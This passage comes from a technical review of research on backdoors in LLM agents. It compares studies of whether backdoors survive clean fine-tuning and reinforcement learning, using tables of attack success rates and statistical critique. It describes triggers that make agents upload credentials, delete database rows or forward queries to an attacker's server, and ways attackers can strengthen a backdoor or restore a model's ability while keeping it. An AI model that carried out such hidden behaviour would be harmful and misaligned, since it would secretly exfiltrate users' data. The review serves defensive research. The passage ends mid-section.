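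ChatGLM3-6B also kept its backdoor, although it does not descend from AgentLM, so familiar data cannot be the whole explanation. Across its four tests, it took the malicious action in 111 of 112 cases before clean fine-tuning and 109 after. However, it had just been trained on the same kinds of task during the backdoor stage, and poisoned trajectories also contain plenty of ordinary work, particularly in the operating-system data. ChatGLM3-6B may therefore also have had little left to learn when clean training began.

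### What did the experiment leave out?

Wang and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data or the length of the clean training, and they did not try full-weight retraining, which can alter every parameter the attacker changed. They tried to remove only backdoors inserted with QLoRA. They did not test whether clean data could more easily remove the weaker backdoor that AdaLoRA had produced on the operating-system task.

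Wang and colleagues also left out the web-navigation task. AgentInstruct has only 122 web-navigation trajectories, each one step long, so a tenth of them would have provided about 12 test cases. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, a limit they attribute to the cost of training. They add that results might differ for larger models or other tasks, and they do not know whether an effective defense exists. These caveats are more cautious than their abstract, which describes the attacks as extremely robust.

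A later experiment varied two things that Wang and colleagues had held fixed. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a backdoored database-management agent built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The backdoor's trigger was a common word in requests to change a record, and its malicious action was to delete the affected rows. They fine-tuned the agent on clean data from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the ASR after one, two and three epochs.

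| Clean conversations | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 95% | 93% |

More data and more epochs both lowered the attack success rate, but only slightly. AgentInstruct contains 538 database trajectories. If Li and colleagues used all of them and tested on a fifth, as they describe, the fall from 98% to 93% amounts to about five cases. The decline is regular enough to suggest a real effect, but too small for retraining to work as a defense.

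This experiment extends the original finding to a newer model and a larger clean dataset, but the training data again contained little that was new to the agent. Li and colleagues had included 2,000 ShareGPT conversations in the backdoor training to keep the agent from specializing too narrowly, so it had already learned to hold such conversations while keeping its backdoor. The clean data also contained no database work, which a developer who wanted a better database agent would include.

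Li and colleagues ran this test as a comparison for ReAgent, their own method for finding inconsistencies between the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its actions. They used a single learning rate and had little reason to search for the best settings for clean fine-tuning. Their experiment shows that modest retraining on general conversation fails, but they did not test intensive retraining on agent data, which might succeed.

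### How later work treats the result

*BadAgent Extension* (Yanes Garrido and Fernandez Arias, 2026), a chapter in a book edited by Puya Pakshad and Marwan Omar, builds directly on Wang and colleagues' attack. Yanes Garrido and Fernandez Arias fine-tuned AgentLM-based agents for operating-system and web-browsing tasks, using visible and invisible triggers and several proportions of poisoned data. The backdoors often worked just as well in unfamiliar domains, but invisible triggers had a significantly lower attack success rate than visible ones.

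The second finding qualifies the original web-navigation results, which came from an invisible button. Neither finding concerns persistence. Unlike clean fine-tuning, moving an agent to a new domain does not change its weights. The chapter's abstract reports no test after clean fine-tuning, so the extension does not strengthen the evidence that these backdoors survive it.

Surveys summarize the original result in a sentence or two. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) says clean fine-tuning had "limited efficacy" against the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it generally left attack success above 90%, which is accurate, although one agent scored exactly 90%. The paper also warns that the original study's main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which bears on how easily an attacker could plant the backdoor,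 not on how well it survives.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, write that the attack success rate showed "almost no decline" after retraining. They list as limitations that the models were small, the experiments covered three tasks, and clean data was the only kind of defense. But the retraining covered only two of those tasks, and their summary mentions neither the small test sets nor the missing training settings. A reader who saw only this summary could easily mistake the result for a general finding about clean fine-tuning, but it comes from about 58 clean trajectories on one task and 105 on the other.

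## Do later experiments agree?

Clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors much more in some later experiments than in others. Boisvert and colleagues retrained customer-service and web agents on thousands of clean samples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. Zhan and colleagues retrained software-engineering agents far more intensively, and the rate fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. The intensity of the clean training is a strong candidate for the main cause of this difference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure yet.

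### Customer-service and web agents

Boisvert and colleagues backdoored models, then adapted them as a developer who had downloaded one might. The τ-Bench models learned their backdoor in a simulated retail store, from about one poisoned sample for every two clean ones. The hypothetical developer wanted an airline agent.

The researchers prepared clean sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 samples. Each set contained the same 70 airline trajectories, and the rest were general tool-calling conversations from a public collection called Glaive. Airline data made up 7% of the smallest set and 1.4% of the largest. Only the general data increased, so the experiment tested whether more training on general tool use removes a backdoor, but not whether more airline data would.

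After two passes through the data, the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models both still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% on airline tasks, whichever clean set they had trained on. Task success rose at first, so the agents learned something from the training. The researchers also repeated the test on the larger model with LoRA, using 500 and 1,000 clean samples, and the ASR was 100% both times.

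The airline test has only 25 tasks, and each agent attempted every task three times. If those 75 attempts were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true ASR as low as 95%. If an agent always did the same thing on the same task, the true ASR could be as low as 86%. Either way, these backdoors lost little of their effectiveness.

The smaller model clearly had a working backdoor after clean training, but it is hard to measure how much the training changed it. In a separate airline test before any clean training, the smaller model leaked data in 55% of cases, compared with 98% for the larger model. If the earlier and later tests are comparable, clean training strengthened the smaller model's backdoor, which may have happened because practice with tools made the agent better at writing all tool calls, including the malicious one. Judging by the standard errors, however, the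 earlier test probably covered all 50 airline tasks, not just the 25 used in the later one.

On WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues gave the developer clean data from the same collection they had poisoned, with the malicious samples removed. They describe fine-tuning on this data as a strong defense because the clean examples show correct behavior in the setting where the backdoor operates. The ASR remained at 100% on 165 tasks, each attempted twice.

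Retraining on the original clean examples may be a weaker defense than it appears, because the poisoned dataset also contained them. The agent had already trained on them while learning the backdoor, so it had little left to learn from them. The AgentLM models in the first retraining experiment had the same problem.

### Software-engineering agents

Zhan and colleagues gave their agents unfamiliar data and much more of it. They built bug-fixing agents from three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short comment in code that the agent reads, and the malicious action was uploading a credentials file to the attacker's server.

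They split about 9,000 recorded trajectories into groups so that no repair task appeared in more than one. One group supplied 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples for inserting the backdoor, another supplied 5,000 successful trajectories for the developer's SFT, and a third supplied the test cases. The developer's data was therefore new to the agent, but it came from the same kind of work in which the trigger would appear.

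The developer made 3,000 updates of eight trajectories each, nearly five passes through the data. The table shows each agent's ASR on 100 triggered test cases and the share of 300 real software issues it resolved.

| Model | ASR before SFT | ASR after SFT | 95% interval for ASR after | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 4–15% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
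| 7B | 100% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 3–14% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The two smaller agents resolved more issues after SFT than before, so a general loss of ability does not explain the fall in their ASR. The 30B result is harder to interpret. Inserting the backdoor cut the share of issues that model resolved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so few developers would have adopted it, and clean training did not reverse the drop.

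The ASR did not fall smoothly during training, and the final ASR depended heavily on where the trigger appeared. The results above come from triggers at random points in a trajectory. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point, the ASR after SFT was 0% for the 3B model, 2% for the 7B model and 6% for the 30B model. Changing only the trigger's position made a tenfold difference for the 7B model.

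Results also differed in an earlier version of the experiment, in which some tasks could appear in more than one data group. The training procedure was the same, but the ASR after SFT was 49% for the 3B model and 40% for the 7B model. Sampling error on 100 cases cannot explain the difference between 8% and 49%. The overlap may have helped the backdoor survive, but only two complete trajectories appeared in both the insertion data and the developer's data. Other differences between the two versions, including chance variation between training runs, could also have contributed. The range from 7% to 20% is therefore not a reliable forecast for other software-engineering agents, even ones trained in nearly the same way.

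Zhan and colleagues then continued training the 7B model to see whether the rest of the backdoor would disappear. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 trajectories lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. They then continued training in two ways from a point near the end of that run. The ASR stayed at 16% for 800 more updates on the same data, but fell to 2% after 3,100 more updates on 4,871 trajectories that the model had never seen.

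Continued training on fresh data thus seems to remove more of a backdoor than repeating the original data does. But the training on fresh data ran almost four times as long, and its trajectories recorded failed repairs, whereas the original ones recorded successes. Zhan and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of new data, and that they did not establish whether the agent still performed its tasks well.

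### Agents that operate graphical interfaces

Agents that use screenshots to decide where to click need visual grounding, the ability to find the place on the screen that matches a description such as "the search button". In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for this ability. Their trigger was a small patch of visual noise, and the agent learned to click on the patch instead of the correct element.

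The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune the models, versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on clean examples of phone and web tasks. Each model has a part that processes images and a part that processes language, and the researchers tried poisoning both parts or either one alone.

| Poisoned part | Model | ASR before clean fine-tuning | ASR after, phone tasks | ASR after, web tasks |
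|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2B | 94% | 73–75% | 91–94% |
| Both | 7B | 95% | 86–91% | 97–98% |
| Vision only | 2B | 94% | 74–75% | 84–92% |
| Vision only | 7B | 96% | 83–91% | 97–99% |
| Language only | 2B | 77% | 9–17% | 14–53% |
| Language only | 7B | 88% | 50–61% | 79–83% |

Agents built from clean models clicked on the patch in at most 6% of cases. The test before fine-tuning measured grounding alone and the tests afterward measured steps in a task, so small differences between their results mean little. The large gap between backdoors in the vision part and those in the language part is more informative, because all the agents received the same kind of clean training.

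Ye and colleagues found a similar gap when they fine-tuned poisoned models on clean grounding data before building an agent. When the backdoor was only in the language part, clean data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the ASR from 80% to 40%. When it was in the vision part, even 50% had little effect, possibly because a model can adapt to new tasks without much change to how it processes images. These results can't be applied directly to agents that read only text.

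Attackers can also create a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this with fewer than ten neurons in *Lazare, veni foras*, but they do not report the ASR after clean fine-tuning.

### The experiments side by side

The table below lists the experiments that measured an agent backdoor after clean fine-tuning. Poison share is the proportion of poisoned examples in the data that created the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues report poisoned examples as a percentage of clean examples, so their 50% and 25% become about 33% and 20% here. A dash marks a missing figure.

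| Experiment | Model | Task | Poison share | Clean training | Closeness to the trigger's context | Test size | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three models, 6–13B | Operating system | 50% | About 58 trajectories, QLoRA | Same kind of task | 20 tasks | 98% → 97–100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three models, 6–13B | Web shopping | 50% | About 105 trajectories, QLoRA | Same kind of task | 36 tasks | 95% → 94% |
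| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Database | — | 1,000 or 3,000 conversations, 3 epochs | General chat, no database work | About 108 tasks | — → 93–95% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | Airline service | 33% | 1,000–5,000 samples, 2 epochs, all weights | 70 airline trajectories, the rest general tool use | 25 tasks, 3 attempts each | 55% (different test) → over 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Airline service | 33% | As above | As above | 25 tasks, 3 attempts each | 98% (different test) → over 90% |
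| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Airline service | 33% | 500 or 1,000 samples, 3 epochs, LoRA | 70 airline trajectories, the rest general tool use | 25 tasks, 3 attempts each | 98% (different test) → 100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 7–8B | Web browsing | 20% | Thousands of samples, all weights | Same collection, poison removed | 165 tasks, 2 attempts each | 100% → 100% |
| Ye and colleagues, both parts poisoned | Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B | Phone and web interfaces | 10% | Phone or web task data, LoRA | Similar screens, new tasks | — | 94–95% (different test) → 73–98% |
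| Ye and colleagues, language part only | Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B | Phone and web interfaces | 10% | As above | As above | — | 77–88% (different test) → 9–83% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen Coder 3B, 7B, 30B | Software repair | 50% | 5,000 trajectories, 3,000 updates | Same kind of task, new instances | 100 unfinished trajectories | 100% → 8%, 20%, 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, earlier data split | Qwen Coder 3B, 7B | Software repair | 50% | As above | Same kind of task, some overlap | 100 unfinished trajectories | 100% → 49%, 40% |

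In most of the rows, clean training barely reduced the backdoor. But the rows are not independent tests, because several come from the same team, use the same models or apply the same weak form of retraining. Counting them would misrepresent how often backdoors survive in practice.

### What could explain the gap?

No experiment has varied the differences between these studies one at a time, so any explanation is provisional. The easiest difference to measure is how intense the clean training was. Optimizers in the Adam family, which are standard for language models, change each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. The learning rate times the number of updates is therefore a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move during training.

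| Clean training | Learning rate | Updates | Rough ceiling on movement | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, 1,000 samples | 0.000001 | About 63 | 0.00006 | Over 90% |
| τ-Bench, 5,000 samples | 0.000001 | About 313 | 0.0003 | Over 90% |
| WebArena, if all 45,000 samples | 0.00001–0.00002 | About 700 | 0.007–0.014 | 100% |
| Software repair | 0.00005 | 3,000 | 0.15 | 7–20% |

The ceiling for the software-repair agents is nearly 500 times that of the longest τ-Bench run and at least ten times that of the WebArena run. These figures are crude because they ignore batch size and any reduction of the learning rate during training, and because weights often move back and forth instead of in one direction. Still, a difference this large could by itself explain why the τ-Bench backdoors survived.

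Clean training was also weak on τ-Bench relative to the training that inserted the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the clean stage and made fewer updates. Zhan and colleagues used the same peak rate for both stages and made three times as many clean updates. Developers who adapt a model for a new job might do either, depending on how much they want to change it.

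Intensity probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhan and colleagues roughly doubled the number of updates on the same data and removed only three more percentage points, whereas fresh data removed most of what was left. The reason may again be that the data was familiar, as with AgentLM and WebArena. In the 30B model, average training loss fell from about 0.22 at the start of SFT to below 0.03 at the end, so little was left to correct.

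Clean data from the trigger's own setting is not enough to remove a backdoor. The WebArena agent and Wang and colleagues' agents were both trained on such data and kept their backdoors. Such data might help if the training is intensive enough, as a different kind of retraining suggests. Huang and colleagues trained backdoored agents on data containing a second backdoor, so the table above excludes their runs. The original backdoor sometimes survived intact, but never when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages.

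Model size and family seem less likely to explain why some backdoors survived and others didn't. Boisvert and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both tested 3B and 7B models from the Qwen 2.5 family, although Zhan and colleagues used versions specialized for code. Training only small added matrices doesn't explain survival either, since the τ-Bench and WebArena backdoors also survived training that changed all the weights. Nor does a higher share of poisoned examples, since the software-repair agents lost most of their ASR despite having the highest share, along with Wang and colleagues' agents.

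The triggers differ too. The τ-Bench trigger is a privacy notice in ordinary prose, while the software-repair trigger is a brief code comment. Boisvert and colleagues found that models learn prose triggers from fewer examples than they need for random strings. Models might also retain prose triggers better, but none of the clean fine-tuning experiments in the table compares how well the two kinds persist.

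Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Zhan and colleagues score single continuations, while Boisvert and colleagues score whole tasks, in which the trigger stays in the context for many steps. If an agent had an independent 20% chance of taking the malicious action at each step, it would need about ten steps to reach a 90% chance of taking it at least once. At 7% per step, it would need about 32.

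A long task could offer that many chances, so the effect is not negligible. But the poisoned trajectories train the agent to act as soon as the trigger appears. The attacker never trained it to act after first passing the trigger without acting, so it is probably less likely to act later. Running the software-repair agents through whole tasks would show how much this matters. A more ambitious experiment would apply Zhan and colleagues' clean training schedule to the τ-Bench models, with enough new airline data to support it.

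### What does a 7% success rate mean?

Backdoors survived clean fine-tuning in both sets of results, but to very different degrees. Clean training barely reduced the τ-Bench and WebArena backdoors, while it removed most of the software-repair backdoor. If 1,000 agents like the retrained 30B model each encountered the trigger once, about 70 would leak their credentials instead of all 1,000.

An attacker who needs only one success benefits from repeated encounters. If each encounter succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ encounters is

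$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| ASR | 1 encounter | 10 encounters | 50 encounters | 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 7% | 7% | 52% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With a 7% ASR, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters. This estimate is uncertain because seven successes in the original test's 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%, which puts the chance between 25% and 78%.

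The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but Zhan and colleagues made the model choose its most probable next token every time, so an identical context always produced an identical action. Their 7% means that the backdoor worked in seven of 100 different contexts, not that each context had a 7% chance of triggering it. An attacker who repeatedly showed such an agent the same file would get the same result every time. The formula applies better to an attacker who can place the trigger in many different files or projects, or to agents whose outputs include some randomness.

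Failed attempts do this attacker very little harm, because the user sees nothing unusual. A comment in a popular code library could reach many agents in many contexts without further effort. If a developer's agent reads code from strangers every day, reducing the ASR to 7% mostly delays a successful attack rather than preventing it. The same reduction could remove most of the risk for an agent that encounters outside content only a few times and has access to little of value.

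## Does reinforcement learning remove what is left?

In the experiments that tested it, reinforcement learning on task success did not remove agents' backdoors. A customer-service agent kept its backdoor at nearly full strength, and software-engineering agents kept theirs at roughly the strength that remained after clean SFT. This is largely because the training rewards finished tasks, and most backdoors let the agent finish. If the malicious action helps the agent earn reward, the training can turn a nearly dormant backdoor into a strong one.

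### How GRPO scores an attempt

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gives each attempt at a task a score relative to the others, called its advantage. In the form that *Part I* (2025) gives, the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

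Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds five times, earning 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$, so

$$\hat{A}_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx 0.77, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.625}{0.484} \approx -1.29$$

If all eight attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure.

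*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. A common remedy is to drop the division, which makes the advantages in the example 0.375 and −0.625. Their signs stay the same, so dropping it doesn't affect whether training encourages or discourages an attempt.

### What the reward leaves out

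Apart from some limits on step size and adjustments for length, one GRPO update moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token that the agent wrote in attempt $i$, and $h_{i,t}$ is everything in its context at that point. The sum covers only what the agent did in situations it met. If the trigger appears in none of the eight attempts, and the agent never takes the malicious action without it, the sum has no term for the malicious action. The five successes and three failures carry information about fixing bugs. They can change the agent's response to the trigger only as a side effect, through weights that both behaviors share.

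Clean SFT has the same gap, yet it removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' agents, so side effects can be large. They may be smaller in reinforcement learning. Syros and colleagues cite research that attributes SFT's forgetting to making a model imitate fixed recordings of another model's work. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts and forgets less, so it should also keep more of its backdoor.

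Now suppose the task does contain the trigger. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes the malicious action, $s_1$ its chance of completing the task when it does, and $s_0$ its chance when it doesn't. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of attempts that include the malicious action is

$$s_1 - \big[q s_1 + (1-q) s_0\big] = (1-q)(s_1 - s_0)$$

If the malicious action has no effect on the task, $s_1$ equals $s_0$ and the average advantage is zero, so the reward does not discourage the action. In any one group, chance can still make the advantage positive or negative. For example, four of the eight bug-fixing attempts might also leak a password file. If three of those four fix the bug and only two of the other four do, the leaking attempts have an average advantage of 0.125. If the counts are reversed, it is −0.125. Over many groups these differences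 cancel out. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training reinforces a leak in a successful attempt as much as the fix.

The result changes if the malicious action ruins the task. Syros and colleagues call such actions truncating, and give the example of deleting the files the agent is working on. Here $s_1$ is close to zero, so training discourages the action, but only if the trigger appears in the developer's training tasks, which is unlikely for an obscure trigger. Training also fails to discourage the action if $q$ is 1, because every attempt then goes wrong in the same way and GRPO has no better attempt to compare them with.

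### When the developer runs it

Boisvert and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a backdoor at full strength. They took the 7-billion-parameter agent from their data-poisoning experiment and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

| | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 35.4% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 45.3% |
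| ASR | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Nearly all the improvement in task success came in the first epoch. If the test used the usual 115 retail tasks, with three attempts at each, one attempt accounts for about 0.3 percentage points. The final dip in ASR is smaller than that, so it isn't meaningful.

Boisvert and colleagues explain that a reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalize an agent for leaking data if it still completes the task. This agrees with the formula above, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because no training task contained the trigger, and that alone is enough to explain the result. Their agent also had no clean SFT between poisoned training and reinforcement learning.

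Zhan and colleagues ran clean SFT and then trained each agent with reinforcement learning for 150 steps on a pool of 1,600 software-repair tasks, with four attempts per task. Their reward gives partial credit, which matters for agents this weak. An agent that succeeds 7% of the time fails all four attempts at about three-quarters of its tasks, and it would learn nothing from those tasks under a pass-or-fail reward.

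| Model | ASR, random trigger position | ASR, earliest trigger position | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% → 7% | 0% → 0% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| 7B | 20% → 20% | 2% → 2% | 6.7% → 9.0% |
| 30B | 7% → 8% | 6% → 12% | 5.3% → 4.7% |

When the trigger was at random positions, the three agents together took the malicious action in 35 of 300 cases both before and after reinforcement learning. None of them took it in the 100 matching cases without the trigger.

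One likely reason for so little change is that this stage barely moved the weights. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the SFT rate, and it ran for far fewer steps. Assuming one update per step, each weight could move by at most roughly 0.00008 (learning rate times updates), a limit 2,000 times lower than in the SFT stage. That limit is close to the one for the shortest clean SFT run on τ-Bench, which also left its backdoor above 90%. Large-scale reinforcement learning like Cursor's for Composer 2 might have a bigger effect, but none of these experiments comes near that scale.

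Other kinds of backdoor have also survived reinforcement learning. In the *Sleeper Agents* study, backdoors persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at safety. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that GRPO sometimes lowered the attack success rate after poisoned pretraining, but only modestly.

### Is the rise from 6% to 12% real?

Zhan and colleagues describe the doubling of the 30B agent's ASR as a sign that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. The agent took six malicious actions in 100 test cases before reinforcement learning and twelve in 100 after it. If the two tests had used separate cases and the true rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five.

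The tests used the same 100 cases, so a paired comparison is more sensitive. Its result depends on how many cases changed in each direction, which the paper does not report. If six cases switched to the malicious action and none switched away from it, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If seven switched to it and one switched away, the figure would be 7%, which most researchers would not count as significant.

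Even the 3% is weak evidence, because this is one of twelve comparisons. The researchers tested three models with two trigger positions, using both the original backdoor and a version the attacker had refined before release. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach the 3% level could be as high as about a third. The ASR rose in five comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in four. The largest rise was from 34% to 42%, for the refined backdoor in the 7B model.

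One increase in the earlier version of the experiment, which had overlapping data groups, is harder to dismiss as chance. With the trigger at the earliest position, the 7B agent's ASR rose from 51% to 70%. If the two rates were measured on separate test cases, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If they were measured on the same cases, the difference would be significant however the individual results paired up. With random trigger positions, the increases were smaller, from 40% to 44% for the 7B agent and from 49% to 55% for the 3B agent.

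The test can rule out chance in the choice of cases, but not in the training run. A second run with different random attempts might have produced a different ASR, and only repeated runs would show how much it varies. It is also unclear why reinforcement learning would strengthen this backdoor. A general improvement in tool use might explain it, but the 30B agent's ASR rose while the agent resolved slightly fewer issues. Zhan and colleagues consider both the mechanism and the reproducibility of the increases unresolved.

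### When the attacker runs it

Syros and colleagues also found that a backdoor survived reinforcement learning, but in their experiment the attacker ran this stage before releasing the model. Planting the backdoor by SFT had made the coding agents worse at ordinary work, which might have put off users. The attacker used GRPO to restore the agents' ordinary performance.

The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, trained on between 100 and 200 coding tasks with eight attempts at each task in each training step. The malicious action installs a hidden script that sends the user's later commands to the attacker, and it runs alongside the task without preventing the agent from finishing. The scores below are average rewards on tasks done in a terminal (TerminalBench-Lite) and on real software issues (SWE-bench Verified).

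| Model | Stage | Terminal tasks | Software issues | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Clean original | 31.0% | 42.9% | — |
| 4B | After backdoor SFT | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B | After 12 GRPO steps | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B | Clean original | 40.9% | 54.3% | — |
| 9B | After backdoor SFT | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B | After 22 GRPO steps | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The ASR comes from 20 runs in each of five unfamiliar code repositories, so the changes in the last column amount to one or two runs.

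The smaller model clearly recovered its ordinary ability and ended up better than the original on terminal tasks. The larger model's scores hardly changed. Syros and colleagues report that it recovered too, but this is true only when runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. Without those runs, its terminal score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, compared with 51.3% for the clean original. The scores in the table, which include those runs, are the better guide to whether a victim would be satisfied, because SFT had made the agents slower and a user would notice a timeout.

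The paper concludes that training on benign behavior is not an effective defense against backdoors. The experiment offers only limited support for this, because an attacker can stop after a few steps, measure the attack success rate and discard any run that weakened the backdoor, while a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to stop early and might train for hundreds or thousands of steps. The experiment does show that an attacker can repair a model's abilities without planting the backdoor again.

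The attacker in *SilentCall* directly rewarded the malicious tool call when the trigger was present. The ASR was already at least 99.6% after SFT, and GRPO changed it by no more than 0.2 points. The formula above predicts this small change, since $1-q$ is close to zero when nearly every attempt includes the malicious call.

### A backdoor that earns reward

An attacker can also choose a malicious action that makes $s_1$ larger than $s_0$. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught models to forward the user's question to a server the attacker controls. This gives the attacker a copy of the question, and the server returns the correct answer, so the model scores better.

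The researchers added so few poisoned examples to the SFT data that the models almost never contacted the server afterwards. They then ran GRPO on clean questions about mathematics, medicine, database queries and other subjects, with a reward for correct answers. The attacker did not tamper with the GRPO data, the reward or the training program. The attack requires a training environment that allows outside connections and a server that stays online throughout.

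They tested one version in which any question could set off the call and one that required a trigger. The table shows how often the models contacted the server.

| Model | Version | Before GRPO | After, training questions | After, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No trigger | 0–0.2% | Nearly 100% | About 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No trigger | 0–0.2% | About 98% | About 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trigger | About 1% | — | About 30% |
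| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trigger | Near 0% | — | About 73% |

Without the trigger, the triggered version of Qwen never contacted the server, while Claude Haiku contacted it for about 7% of questions. In three further runs of Claude Haiku without a trigger, the rate on training questions rose to between 40% and 65%, so the increase is repeatable but its size varies. The paper's introduction mentions a rate of up to 95% on triggered inputs, but the matching figures in its appendix compare trigger phrases before reinforcement learning, so they do not measure amplification.

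Lai and colleagues attribute the increase to the advantage. Suppose only one of four attempts at a hard question is right, and it is the one that contacted the server. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four with a pass-or-fail reward. In one Qwen run, the share of attempts that contacted the server rose from 2% to 97% while accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%, so most of the apparent progress came from the attacker's answers.

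The formula also accounts for the timing. The pressure on an action depends on how often the agent tries it as well as on its advantage. If $q$ is the only thing that training can change, the average reward rises with the log-odds of the malicious action at the rate

$$q(1-q)(s_1 - s_0)$$

This is tiny when $q$ is near 0, grows quickly as the action becomes common, and shrinks again near 1. In the main Qwen run without a trigger, the recorded call rate stayed at exactly 0% for 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. When the researchers started from a more lightly poisoned model, the rate did not increase in 600 steps.

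They report that attempts contacting the server began to earn higher advantages around step 80, when the recorded call rate was still zero. These two results are hard to reconcile, because GRPO can only score attempts that have occurred. A few early calls, too rare to show up in the recorded rate, would explain the discrepancy.

The model can also learn other behavior from the server's answers. In one test, the answers recommended a brand of 3D printer, and Qwen copied the recommendation into its replies. The share of its replies to new questions that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server's answers contained insecure code, the share of insecure answers to new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers the model gave without contacting the server. An unpoisoned model stayed at 2%. Claude Haiku refused to copy the brand recommendation but still forwarded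 questions to the server.

These results are compatible with those of Boisvert and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues. The trigger Lai and colleagues chose was a standard instruction for answering multiple-choice questions. It appears in many public datasets, so the training tasks contained it. Their malicious action also raised the reward, whereas leaking a password file doesn't help fix a bug. If both conditions held for a software-engineering agent, the 7% that survives SFT would be a much stronger starting point than the near-zero rates from which Lai and colleagues' backdoors grew.

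That remains untested, because the models in this experiment are agents only in a minimal sense. Software executes their tool calls and returns the results, but each task is a single question with at most one call before the final answer, and the prompt doesn't mention that tools are available. The server also had a stored answer to every question in the training and test sets. An attacker would find it much harder to supply the right repair for a company's private code, and a model would have many ways to earn the reward on a long coding task without using the server.

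## Why do some backdoors survive and others fade?

A backdoor is more likely to survive clean SFT if the model is almost certain to take the malicious action at release, and if the clean updates push the weights in a direction that favors the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues measured both properties in software-engineering agents. They also showed that an attacker can improve both before releasing a model. Doing so raised one agent's attack success rate (ASR) after clean SFT from 20% to 74%. Nobody has measured either property in the earlier agents whose backdoors survived almost intact, but light clean training alone may explain why those backdoors survived.

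### Forgetting as a side effect

Clean trajectories don't contain the trigger, so an agent that leaks a password file when the trigger appears has the same clean loss as one that ignores the trigger, provided the two behave the same otherwise. Clean fine-tuning can therefore weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of learning something else, by changing weights that the backdoor also depends on.

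Clean fine-tuning barely changes some of the weights that a backdoor relies on. A language model stores a vector for each word, and Kurita and colleagues point out that the vector for a rare trigger word gets almost no gradient from clean data. But the layers that process this vector also process ordinary words, so clean fine-tuning can still change how the model responds to the trigger.

### One step of clean training

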